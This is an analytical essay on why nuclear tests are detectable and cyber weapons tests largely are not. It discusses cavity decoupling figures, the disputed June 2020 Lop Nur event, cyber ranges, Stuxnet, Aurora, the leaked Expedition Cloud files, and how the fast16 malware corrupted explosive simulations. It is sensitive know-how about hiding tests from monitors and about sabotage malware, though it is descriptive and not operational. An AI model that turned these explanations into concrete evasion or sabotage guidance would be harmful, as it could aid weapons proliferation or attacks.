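When a nuclear device explodes in a large underground cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so the pressure on them is much lower than if the device were packed tightly in rock. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure stays below what the rock can bear. The walls then flex and spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves that leave the site are much weaker.

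Researchers express the effect as a decoupling factor, which is the actual yield divided by the apparent yield. The highest on record is 70, which Liang takes from the National Academies' 2012 report. It comes from Sterling, an American nuclear test in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966. The device had a yield of 380 tons but looked from a distance like an explosion of five or six tons. The test used a cavity made by an earlier, larger nuclear explosion, so the method is poorly suited to a state that wants to keep its whole program secret.

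For hard rock such as granite, the same report estimated a factor of only 20 to 40. The factor also depends on the cavity's shape. A sphere works best, while chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like spaces have given factors of about 5 to 10, according to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

By the Semipalatinsk formula, a fully coupled explosion of 300 tons (0.3 kilotons) would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log(0.3), or about 4.1. A decoupling factor of 40 reduces the apparent yield to 7.5 tons, which lowers the magnitude by 0.75 × log(40), or 1.2, to about 2.9. The table repeats the calculation for the other factors.

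| Where the 300-ton device explodes | Decoupling factor | Apparent yield (tons) | Magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In close contact with hard rock | 1 | 300 | 4.1 |
| In a tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 60 to 30 | 3.5 to 3.3 |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 15 to 7.5 | 3.1 to 2.9 |
| In a large cavity in salt | 70 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

These magnitudes are rough because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions, but they give a sense of how hard small tests are to detect. Kitov estimates that the official catalog for the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, is complete only down to a magnitude of about 4.0. A fully coupled test of 300 tons would probably appear in it, while a decoupled one could easily be missing.

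Hiding a test this way takes a lot of digging. According to Kitov, a cavity that could hide one kiloton would have a radius of about 20 meters. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so even for 300 tons, miners would have to remove about 10,000 cubic meters of rock and put it where satellites would not detect it. Gas could also leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, though this seems less certain than Kitov thinks, since stations found no clear traces of xenon after several of North Korea's much larger tests. A thick layer of salt would hold the gas better, but not every test site has one.

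The tester also cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will work. According to the National Academies' report, as Liang quotes it, this uncertainty "would present a difficult technical challenge". A tester who planned for a factor of 40 and got 10 would produce a signal almost half a magnitude stronger than expected. The monitors do not know the factor either, so they cannot work out the true yield.

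Monitoring can also be much more sensitive where a state has tested before. A 2020 report from a center at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Liang cites, suggested that the IMS might detect underground explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites by using recordings of earlier events as templates. But such a small event is harder to identify than to detect, as the dispute over Lop Nur soon showed.

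### The dispute over June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that China had carried out one "yield producing nuclear test" on June 22, 2020, and accused it of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concerns.

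Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, provided some evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time on the day of the alleged test. Yeaw placed it at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometers from the station. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but "an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

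The CTBTO gave a different account. On February 6, Floyd had said that its network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On the day of Yeaw's talk, CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tons at which it can identify a test, so it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why only the second statement mentioned these events. The two statements are compatible if Floyd meant only that nothing looked like a nuclear explosion, but many readers must have taken him to mean that the network had recorded nothing.

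The accounts also differ on where the events happened. Yeaw and SWP place the source at or beneath the test site. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart and, by Osugi's reckoning, well over 100 kilometers from the site. These positions are probably not very reliable. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear explosions, found the signal at only one station and said it could not determine the location precisely. At 720 kilometers, an error of five degrees in the measured direction of the waves would shift the source by about 60 kilometers. The two events could therefore have occurred at the same place, and perhaps at Lop Nur, but the public data do not establish either.

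NORSAR also found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as one would expect from an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, especially if only one good station has recorded them. It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place". Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence".

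A magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur on February 27, 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared its waves with older recordings from the region and found that they looked more like those from earlier earthquakes than those from China's past nuclear tests. The event was strong enough for stations at several distances to record it well, but at magnitude 2.75 the same methods have much less data to use.

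Estimates of the size also differ, although less than they seem. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about five tons for a fully coupled explosion of magnitude 2.75, and the Nevada formula gives about 36 tons. NORSAR published a range of 3 to 15 tons, while Dando spoke of perhaps tens of tons. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department, but Yeaw declined to give a yield when he presented the evidence. Osugi writes that Floyd put the events in the hundreds of tons. This looks like a misunderstanding, since Floyd used that phrase for the tests others had reported, not for the signals his network had recorded.

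SWP goes further than the other independent analysts in supporting the American claim. It interprets the first signal as a decoupled explosion and the second as the collapse of the cavity. It multiplies 10 tons by a factor of 20 to 40 and estimates a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that this strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller.

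This reasoning is partly circular. The yield is large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the main reason to suppose decoupling is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without decoupling, the signal would fit about 10 tons of ordinary explosive, less than the 16.3 tons that the United States set off in Nevada in October 2023. The cavity collapse is possible, but it fits the CTBTO's two locations only if these are wrong by tens of kilometers, and a cavity that muffled the explosion well should have kept its walls largely intact. Yeaw himself spoke of a single explosion. SWP acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive and recommends only that Germany take the possibility seriously.

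Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant changes. But they note that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving anything visible in the two images. They also consider the site geologically suited to decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake", whereas Liang notes that China's earlier tests took place in granite or other rock. Decoupling can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70 in salt, compared with 20 to 40 in granite. Salt on the surface of a dry lake would not provide the larger reduction if the tunnels run through granite.

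Rodgers and Bermudez searched earthquake databases and found a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometers away at 10:38 GMT, 80 minutes after the alleged test. This is almost certainly the event that Kitov found in the official bulletin for 10:38, with a magnitude of 3.87. He considered it too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. Rodgers and Bermudez thought it was unlikely to be related to the test site because of its distance and its depth of 10 kilometers.

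Kitov searched for weaker signals by waveform cross-correlation, the technique he and his colleagues had used in North Korea. He knew only the date, from news reports, so he processed three days of data, from June 21 to 23, for a large area around Lop Nur. Using 76 earlier events as templates, his software found 30 events he had not known about, apart from the one in the bulletin, and 12 of the 30 occurred on June 22. No analyst has reviewed them, and he does not identify any as the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which he takes as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

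His results make the signal of June 22 look less unusual, because weak events are common in the region and an event at 9:18 falls within the hours when miners seem to be at work. But his search was a fairly indirect test of the accusation. The templates apparently came from a catalog that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so none would have been a recording of a Chinese nuclear explosion.

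The United States may have better evidence than it has published. A former senior official said information about the test had been declassified, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that US intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small nuclear tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Intelligence agencies can also be wrong. In 1997 the CIA initially took an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

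China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation groundless on February 11 and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before his accusation. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports the charge as if DiNanno had said the 2020 test had a yield in the hundreds of tons, but in his speech that figure described the tests China was supposedly preparing. SWP thinks the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation strengthens the American case, though China would have little to explain if nothing happened that day.

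A nuclear test on June 22, 2020, is possible, but the public evidence is far too weak to prove one. No one has announced any radioactive gas from the event, and any xenon would have decayed long ago. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection soon afterwards. But the inspectors would have needed to know where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 kilometers across, so one area could not have included both of the CTBTO's locations.

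### Subcritical experiments and simulation

Weapon scientists also run subcritical experiments, which the treaty permits and which are much harder to detect than a decoupled explosion. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Physicists use the letter *k* for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A subcritical experiment keeps *k* below 1, so the reaction dies out. If *k* is 0.9, for example, 1,000 fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction stops after about 10,000 in total. If *k* is 2, the number doubles at each step, and a single fission can grow into a one-kiloton explosion in fewer than 80 steps.

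In subcritical experiments, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium and measure how it behaves. The first stage of a thermonuclear weapon begins in a similar way. SWP reports that the United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada since its moratorium began in 1992, and plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The fission in each experiment releases about as much energy as 0.1 milligrams of TNT, roughly five trillion times less than the stated IMS threshold. The ordinary explosives release far more energy, but much too little for distant seismic stations to detect.

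States can also run hydronuclear experiments, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but stops at a very low yield. During the moratorium that began in 1958, American scientists came to suspect that a warhead in the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it could in an accident. President Eisenhower approved a series of small underground experiments near Los Alamos, some of them hydronuclear, and the scientists found and corrected the fault, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

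Safety tests of this kind can produce a larger yield than planned. Rodgers and Bermudez mention one in Nevada in December 1957 that yielded 500 tons. They list a similar accident as one possible explanation for the event at Lop Nur, which may not have been nuclear.

Data from subcritical experiments go into computer models of nuclear weapons. The American laboratories run these models on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. They also use X-ray machines to photograph imploding mock-ups, and a giant laser to study matter under the extreme conditions inside a weapon. According to SWP, the program costs between $10 billion and $16 billion a year. The argument for these methods is that an explosive test mainly shows whether a weapon works, while the newer experiments help scientists understand why.

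But the old tests are still useful for checking simulations. A model contains approximations, and its developers need to know where these are too inaccurate. They can simulate a device that their country exploded decades ago and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. A state with many well-measured tests can do this for many designs, and can be more confident in a new design that resembles an old one. SWP counts 1,054 American tests, 715 Soviet ones and only 45 Chinese ones, which were also measured with poorer instruments. Rodgers and Bermudez give 64 for China, but Liang and Brumfiel agree with the lower figure.

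A test ban therefore favors the states that tested most before it, above all the United States. SWP, like Rodgers and Bermudez, concludes that the United States would lose from a general return to testing because its rivals have more to learn from each explosion. American advocates of testing reply that the plutonium in the warheads is aging and that the models still depend on Cold War data. China's smaller test record also gives it a plausible motive to test in secret, but that is not evidence that it did.

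No foreign seismic or radionuclide station can detect this part of nuclear weapons work. Satellites can show activity at a test site, but not whether the experiments there follow the rules. Images of Lop Nur from 2020 to 2024 show new roads, power lines, tunnels and storage for explosives, and SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites. To show that it was following the rules, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

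Rodgers and Bermudez propose that each side visit the other's test sites and that both agree on a definition of a nuclear test. If the United States insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement allowing very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, with open monitoring. That would raise the legal limit back to roughly what the IMS can detect, but monitoring tests below it would depend entirely on the cooperation of the states conducting them.

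## How cyber weapons are tested on closed networks

The developers of a cyber weapon can often run a full-scale test unnoticed, because they can try the program on copies of the target's computer systems inside a single building. Scientists can learn a lot about nuclear weapons from small experiments, but distant stations would record a full-scale test of a thermonuclear warhead.

Military commanders want these trials so that they can predict a cyber weapon's effects before they use it, just as they want to know a missile's blast radius before they fire it. *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (C4ISRNET, 2021) reports that the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that realistic trials were not routine or rigorous enough to give commanders confidence in the tools. Cyber tools also need testing more often than bombs do, because they commonly depend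 on a flaw in the target's hardware or software, which the owner may repair at any time. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that a guided bomb might stay useful for 5 to 15 years, but that his command's tools rarely lasted six months.

A developer can also skip the test and accept the risk. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that in fiscal year 2025 the US armed services were still fielding parts of Cyber Command's systems after too little testing.

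### The steps of a test

Testers start by gathering information about the target, such as which machines it has, what software they run and how they connect. This can be difficult even for a large military. DOT&E said its testers needed better access to intelligence on targets and their defenses.

The testers then build a replica on a cyber range, mostly from virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical computer can run dozens of them. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey of Chinese ranges for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that virtual machines are cheap to license, so a range can grow quickly at little extra cost. The best government ranges can simulate millions of connections. If the target is a power station or a gas pipeline, engineers may add some real industrial controllers,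 because software often imitates these less reliably. Few organizations pay to copy a whole network in real hardware.

Once the replica works, one team carries out the operation, sometimes against a second team defending the network. Software records the traffic, the state of the machines and what the operators do. Afterwards the staff save or delete the records and reset the replica.

A briefing by the Test Resource Management Center (2017), the Pentagon office that operates the US National Cyber Range, describes automated tools that cut the preparation for a test from weeks or months to hours or days. It also describes "sanitization", in which staff restore every exposed machine to a known, clean state so that they can reuse the equipment even after running malicious code that nobody has fully analyzed. The range hosted 140 events in its first six years, including defensive tests and training.

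The reset also lets researchers repeat an experiment under controlled conditions, which they need to do to learn why an attack succeeded. Urias, Stout and colleagues point out in *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow* that computer networks behave very unpredictably.

### Why so little leaves the site

Testers cannot study a full-scale nuclear explosion without causing one, which releases its energy into the surroundings. A cyber test needs only enough electricity to run some computers. If each server runs 50 virtual machines and draws 500 watts, a replica with 5,000 virtual machines would need 100 servers and 50 kilowatts, about as much as 40 American homes use on average. Many companies have server rooms of this size, so an outsider who measured the power use could not tell which one contained a weapon.

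Some of this work can be done without attacking even a replica network. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* covers a group that develops COLE, a program that predicts the effects of a cyber operation on a model of a network. Its users can compare possible attacks by their predicted effects. By contrast, the group set off buried munitions in fiscal year 2025, including one beneath a two-story structure, to measure the debris and the blast.

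Isolation is also much easier for a cyber tester. Rock carries seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, and the tester has to dig a huge cavity just to muffle them. A computer network carries data only through the connections that people give it, so a cyber tester can isolate it by leaving a cable unplugged. Testers have good reasons to do this even if nobody is watching. According to the 2017 briefing, a trial on a working network could damage other systems, disrupt military operations and expose the flaws and methods that the operators want to keep secret.

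Isolation makes the test less realistic. The abstract of *National Cyber Range Overview* describes realism in an isolated environment as a special challenge because the Pentagon's real networks are so large and varied. Attacks delivered by radio are also difficult to test, and DOT&E wanted better ranges for them. Radio signals could in principle reach a receiver outside the test site, although testers can work in a shielded room. A developer who tries a tool on somebody else's live network gives up most of the protection from outside observation that a closed network provides.

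A cyber test produces data, which the testers can lock away or delete. An underground nuclear test also produces data, but it leaves behind a cavity and radioactive gas.

Failures are just as easy to hide, and the testers can repeat the trial as often as they like. Suppose they run a tool 200 times from the same starting point, and it never crashes the computer it is meant to spy on quietly. They can then be 95 percent confident that it would crash such a computer less than 1.5 percent of the time. At the same confidence level, a warhead designer with six successful explosions and no failures could rule out only failure rates above 39 percent. The cyber testers' figure applies only to the replica, though, and the real network may include a machine they didn't know about.

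### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Dimona

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the part that can fuel reactors and bombs. The worm made the centrifuges spin out of control while the operators saw a recording of normal readings. It appears to have destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, according to *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011).

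The three *New York Times* reporters also wrote that Israel had first tried the worm on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's at Dimona, the guarded desert complex at the center of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons program. This claim rests on unnamed intelligence and military experts, one of whom said the worm had been effective because "the Israelis tried it out". American and Israeli officials refused to discuss what happened at Dimona. Avner Cohen, who has written a book on the Israeli bomb, thought Israel's knowledge of centrifuges had been critical, but said he had "no specific knowledge" of Israel's connection with Stuxnet. An article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* repeated the story the next day without adding any evidence.

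The story that Stuxnet was tested at Dimona is plausible. One part of the worm's code seemed designed to send commands to 984 linked machines, and inspectors later found that Iran had taken exactly 984 centrifuges out of service. The match shows only that the developers knew the Iranian plant very well, and they could have learned its layout without testing anything at Dimona.

If the trial did take place, it would have needed equipment that is much harder to get than servers. The centrifuges were P-1s, an old and unreliable type. The United States had obtained some from Libya and sent them to its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, which may also have helped with Stuxnet, again according to unnamed experts. British and American specialists tried to run some P-1s in England and "failed hopelessly". Foreign intelligence agencies can sometimes track purchases of such equipment. But Dimona had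 reportedly held centrifuges for a long time, so a satellite photograph taken during the trial would probably have looked much like earlier ones.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory attacked a diesel generator to find out whether hackers could physically destroy large machinery. The 27-ton generator could produce 2.25 megawatts, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. The engineers hacked into it and interfered with its circuit breakers, Waltman explains in *Aurora*. The machine shuddered, threw off pieces and gave out black and white smoke.

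The test had a violent physical effect, but people had to be nearby to notice it. The site was in the high desert 32 miles west of Idaho Falls, and WIRED describes a small audience of officials, electric utility executives and researchers. The generator's full output for one minute would have been 135 megajoules, the energy in about 32 kilograms of TNT. Even if all of it had gone into the ground, it would have been far below the IMS threshold of 500 tons. A satellite might have photographed the smoke, but an analyst would have had little reason to suspect hacking.

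There may have been no cyber weapon to find. *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (Control Global, 2020), by an engineer who knew the people involved, argues that damaging the generator took no lines of code and that any competent specialist in protecting power systems could cause the same effect. It disputes a popular account in which 30 lines of code blew up the generator.

The public learned about the test from documents. Later in 2007 the Associated Press obtained a video of it marked "Official Use Only". The news agency called the machine a turbine in its report, which Schneier reproduces in *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*, but the other accounts agree that it was a diesel generator. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security released a video clip and 840 pages about the test to someone who had asked about a series of foreign cyberattacks also called Operation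 Aurora.

### The Expedition Cloud files

Leaked files describe in some detail a Chinese range built for rehearsing attacks, though nobody has published comparable footage of a rehearsal in China. CyberPeace, a Chinese security company with close links to the government, developed the system, which is called Expedition Cloud. The blog NetAskari published some of the design documents, which date back to 2021, in *Critical strike*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gave a fuller account in February 2026 in *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*.

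The client wanted a system for 300 users, with a library of templates for copying the networks of China's "major adversaries in the South China Sea and Indochina Peninsula". These included networks for power, energy transmission and transportation. A reconnaissance group would first map the replica and look for ways in. An attack group would then use that map to choose its route and carry out the operation.

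Expedition Cloud records all network traffic, system activity and operators' decisions, so analysts can replay a whole exercise. They can compare two teams on the same network, or one team's first attempt with its tenth. The designers treated these logs as the main product of an exercise, ahead of any skills the operators gained. Cary, who also reviewed the files, thinks the long-term aim is to automate attacks. Allar Vallaots, of the Estonian cyber range CR14, agrees that AI could use such records to find the best route through a network. He also thinks the strict separation between parts of the system suggests that its users handle classified material or real tools, and are "rehearsing here more than training".

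Even these files do not make clear who would use the range or for what. NetAskari identifies the client as the Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files include a contact list for one of its research departments. The Record says the documents do not identify the state body that commissioned the system, and its experts thought CyberPeace might have sold it to several. The ministry seems a reasonable guess, but the client's written requirements carry no letterhead or signature. The Record also found no specified role for defenders, whereas a design document on NetAskari lists exercises between attacking and defending teams as a possible use. Attack was clearly the priority, though perhaps not the only purpose. The files do not specify missions or describe the hacking tools in detail.

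Expedition Cloud was only partly closed. The inner part, which held the logs and tools, connected to the outer part through devices that let data travel in only one direction. The outer part included a relay server reachable over the public internet, and the client wanted 200 further nodes around the world. NetAskari found some of the addresses listed in the files still active, and traced one to a domain that a provincial police bureau had once operated. Anyone on the internet could have contacted those machines, but an outsider without the files would have seen only a few well-protected servers among millions.

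The leak was an accident. Malware had infected a personal computer that one of the developers shared with his wife, and it seems to have copied their files to a server that anyone could open. The server held both the design documents and the couple's personal papers. The one-way devices could not prevent this because the documents were already outside the system they protected.

### Known buildings and unknown tests

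Outsiders can find many cyber ranges without leaked information. In a 2022 survey, Cary used official publications, state media, contracts and job advertisements to find that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. Cary looked closely at five ranges with ties to the military or the security services.

| Range | What public sources showed | What remained unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
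| National Big Data Cyber Range, Guiyang | Four buildings, their street address and their opening in 2016 | Most technical details |
| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | A yearly hacking contest, with more than 30 teams in 2021 | How closely the range copies the city's real networks |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | A powerful supercomputer and 59 partner organizations | Whether the military practices attacks there |
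| Zhejiang Lab | Recruitment of people who can build ranges, and research on attacking and defending industrial controls | What the experiments involve |
| CASIC, a state-owned aerospace company | A contest in 2021 in which civilians attacked space systems | Whether the satellites were real or simulated |

Ranges usually need only modest computers, but the one at Peng Cheng used a supercomputer. Cary estimates that it was about half as fast as the world's fastest at the time. Researchers also used it for other work, including training a large language model, so outsiders can infer little from its size about what happened on the range.

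In 2019 a Chinese ministry funded Guangzhou University and a military university to develop a way to measure how well malware works on a cyber range. The funding shows that the military was interested in such tests, but it doesn't show which malware the military planned to try.

The survey describes the situation in 2022 and is incomplete. Cary left out general-purpose ranges and the one at China's leading military university for hackers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up the first national range in 2010, but its location was unknown. Expedition Cloud was not among the five ranges Cary examined, although its developers were already designing it in 2021. When the files became public, Cary told The Record that foreign analysts had never before seen Chinese documents that explicitly described targeting foreign networks. Cary also estimated that perhaps fewer than seven countries had made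 this kind of rehearsal part of how they plan operations.

Some other countries are open about having ranges. Estonia's CR14 is known for its part in Locked Shields, a NATO cyber exercise. The US National Cyber Range has grown into a complex with several sites. The Charleston site has a 10,500-square-foot building, about half of it a secure facility for running events, according to OODA Loop's *National Cyber Ranges*. NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River* advertises cyber risk assessments and testing at another site. Eglin Air Force Base's web page for a third site, *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*, lists a phone number. The Pentagon has a separate range in Stafford, Virginia, that has operated since 2009, according to DISA's *Cyber Workforce Development*.

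Foreign sensors cannot count American cyber weapons tests, so outsiders know the number of some of them only because the Pentagon has published it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, observed or supported more than 10 test events for offensive cyber tools in fiscal year 2018, and C4ISRNET reports seven for fiscal year 2020. These counts cover only the events DOT&E attended, so they do not show whether the total rose or fell. The watchdog group POGO reports that the Pentagon has removed links to DOT&E's annual reports for the sake of "operational security", although the reports were still online at the time.

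A range for attack is also hard to tell from a range for defense, because both need a realistic network and people who can break into it. Power companies and universities use ranges, as do AI developers who want to evaluate a model's hacking skills. In Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010), an official working on the US range says its main purpose is to improve defensive skills, although it could also support experiments with attacks. By 2017 a Pentagon briefing listed the "Effectiveness of Cyber Weapons" among the things a range can evaluate. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists both attack and defense as purposes. COLE, the program for predicting the effects of attacks, has also helped assess the security of two American aircraft.

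Inspecting the building from outside would not show what was being tested inside. According to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, the American range could run up to four independent tests at once, at different levels of secrecy. One team could be trying out a weapon while another checked the defenses of a ship.

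## How outsiders have learned of cyber weapons, and whether testing could be monitored

Outsiders have mostly learned about cyber weapons from leaks, victims or by luck, because foreign sensors can't detect a test on a closed network. They usually find the weapon itself, which rarely shows when or where anyone tested it.

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. Fast16, which appears twice, is a sabotage program that secretly changed the results of engineering calculations.

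| Kind of evidence | Example | What outsiders learned | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked documents | Expedition Cloud, already in development in 2021 | The plan of a range for rehearsing attacks, but no particular test | About 5 years |
| A name in leaked hacking tools | Fast16, built in 2005 and named in a leak in 2017 | That American intelligence knew of a program with this name | About 12 years |
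| A sample in a malware collection | Fast16, uploaded in 2017 and explained in 2026 | How the program worked, and its probable purpose | More than 20 years, 8 of them after the upload |
| Code found after use | Stuxnet, installed in Iran in 2007 and found in 2010 | The target and the method, in detail | About 3 years |
| Special equipment | P-1 centrifuges that the United States obtained from Libya | That somebody could have rehearsed an attack on Iran's plant | Public only after the attack |
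| Damage to a live system | The attack on Kyiv's power supply in December 2016 | The effect at once, the malware later | About 6 months for the malware |

The typical delay is probably longer than these examples suggest, because nobody can calculate one for a weapon that is still secret.

Purchases of rare equipment, such as old centrifuges, could in principle give a warning before an attack. But the developers of fast16 needed only commercial software that engineers use to simulate car crashes, and an order for it would hardly have stood out.

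### The fast16 case

The American security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis of fast16, titled *fast16*, in 2026. The analysis lists build dates between June 6 and August 30, 2005, for three of fast16's files. Developers can falsify such dates, but these fit the versions of Windows that fast16 could run on and the age of the software it attacked.

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers (programs that run deep inside Windows) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. Operators could use the list to avoid clashing with friendly or rival hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

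In October 2017 somebody uploaded a sample of the Fast16 malware to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs at once. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019 but could not decipher it for years. He and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to work out what it did, and they announced their results in April 2026. The journalist Kim Zetter, who recounts this history in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, suggests that one of the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file. When SentinelOne published its analysis, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main program as malicious, and with limited confidence.

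Fast16 copied itself between Windows computers on a local network by exploiting weak administrator passwords. It stayed off any machine where it found one of 18 security products. Its driver looked for programs made with Intel's compiler, compared their code with 101 patterns and altered the matching parts as the computer loaded them. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more patterns, most of them tools for engineering or physics. Spreading across the whole network helped hide the sabotage, because an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer.

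Analysts now had the weapon itself but still did not know what it was for. A few days after the first publication, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* described how fast16 distorted a simulation but could not identify the physical process being simulated. The code contained numbers such as 60, 48 and 19 without units. Reversemode guessed that fast16 made a material look stronger than it was, so that something built from it would fail early.

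In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) offered a much more specific explanation. The security company confirmed that fast16 attacked LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs for simulating crashes, materials and explosions. It interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and mostly did so only after the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb. In Symantec's analysis, the 60 and 48 that had puzzled Reversemode are also densities.

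In LS-DYNA, fast16 reduced the calculated stress, which represents the pressure in the uranium. The reduction grew linearly with density, from zero at a density of 30 to 99 percent at 60, so the result was about 3 percent too low at 31 and 10 percent too low at 33.

How the engineers would have interpreted this is less clear. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that they would probably have thought their design had failed and wasted time trying to fix it. He thinks errors of 1 to 5 percent would not have looked unusual. But by Symantec's figures, the error passes 5 percent at a density of about 31.5, so an expert might have noticed something odd in a simulation with stronger compression. When Symantec ran the sabotage, the simulated material was compressed more than it should have been. The company leaves open whether users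 saw false failures, false successes or just strange results.

Fast16 contains separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software. The developers seem to have added instructions for an older version after those for a newer one, and Symantec suggests that the victims may have gone back to older software when their results looked wrong. If so, the attackers were getting regular intelligence about the victims. The order of these additions is probably the best evidence that somebody used fast16, though it is indirect.

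There are only suspicions about who made fast16. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew the name, and the entry seems to refer to a friendly program, but it doesn't identify an author. According to Zero Day, the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* credits SentinelOne with evidence that the United States may have developed it. SentinelOne's own report describes it only as state-level work.

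Iran is the most likely target. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain of this, but Albright, whom it quotes, could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The nuclear specialists who worked with Symantec call Iran a "credible target" in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) is similarly cautious.

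The sources also disagree about how long fast16 came before Stuxnet. SentinelOne says at least five years, Symantec about two and Zero Day about one. They seem to be counting to different events, since Stuxnet's developers were already at work in 2005, installed it in Iran in 2007 and kept it hidden until 2010. Zero Day also reports that the developers carried out a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, four years before the public learned of Stuxnet, and that President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results.

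Seismic stations record a nuclear test within minutes. Xenon from North Korea's 2013 test reached a detector late, but still after only 55 days. By contrast, more than 20 years passed between the latest build date in fast16 and the first public analysis of it. Even this comparison understates the difference, because the researchers found the weapon rather than a test of it, and outsiders still don't know when, where or how often the developers tested it.

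### The argument that testing must come into the open

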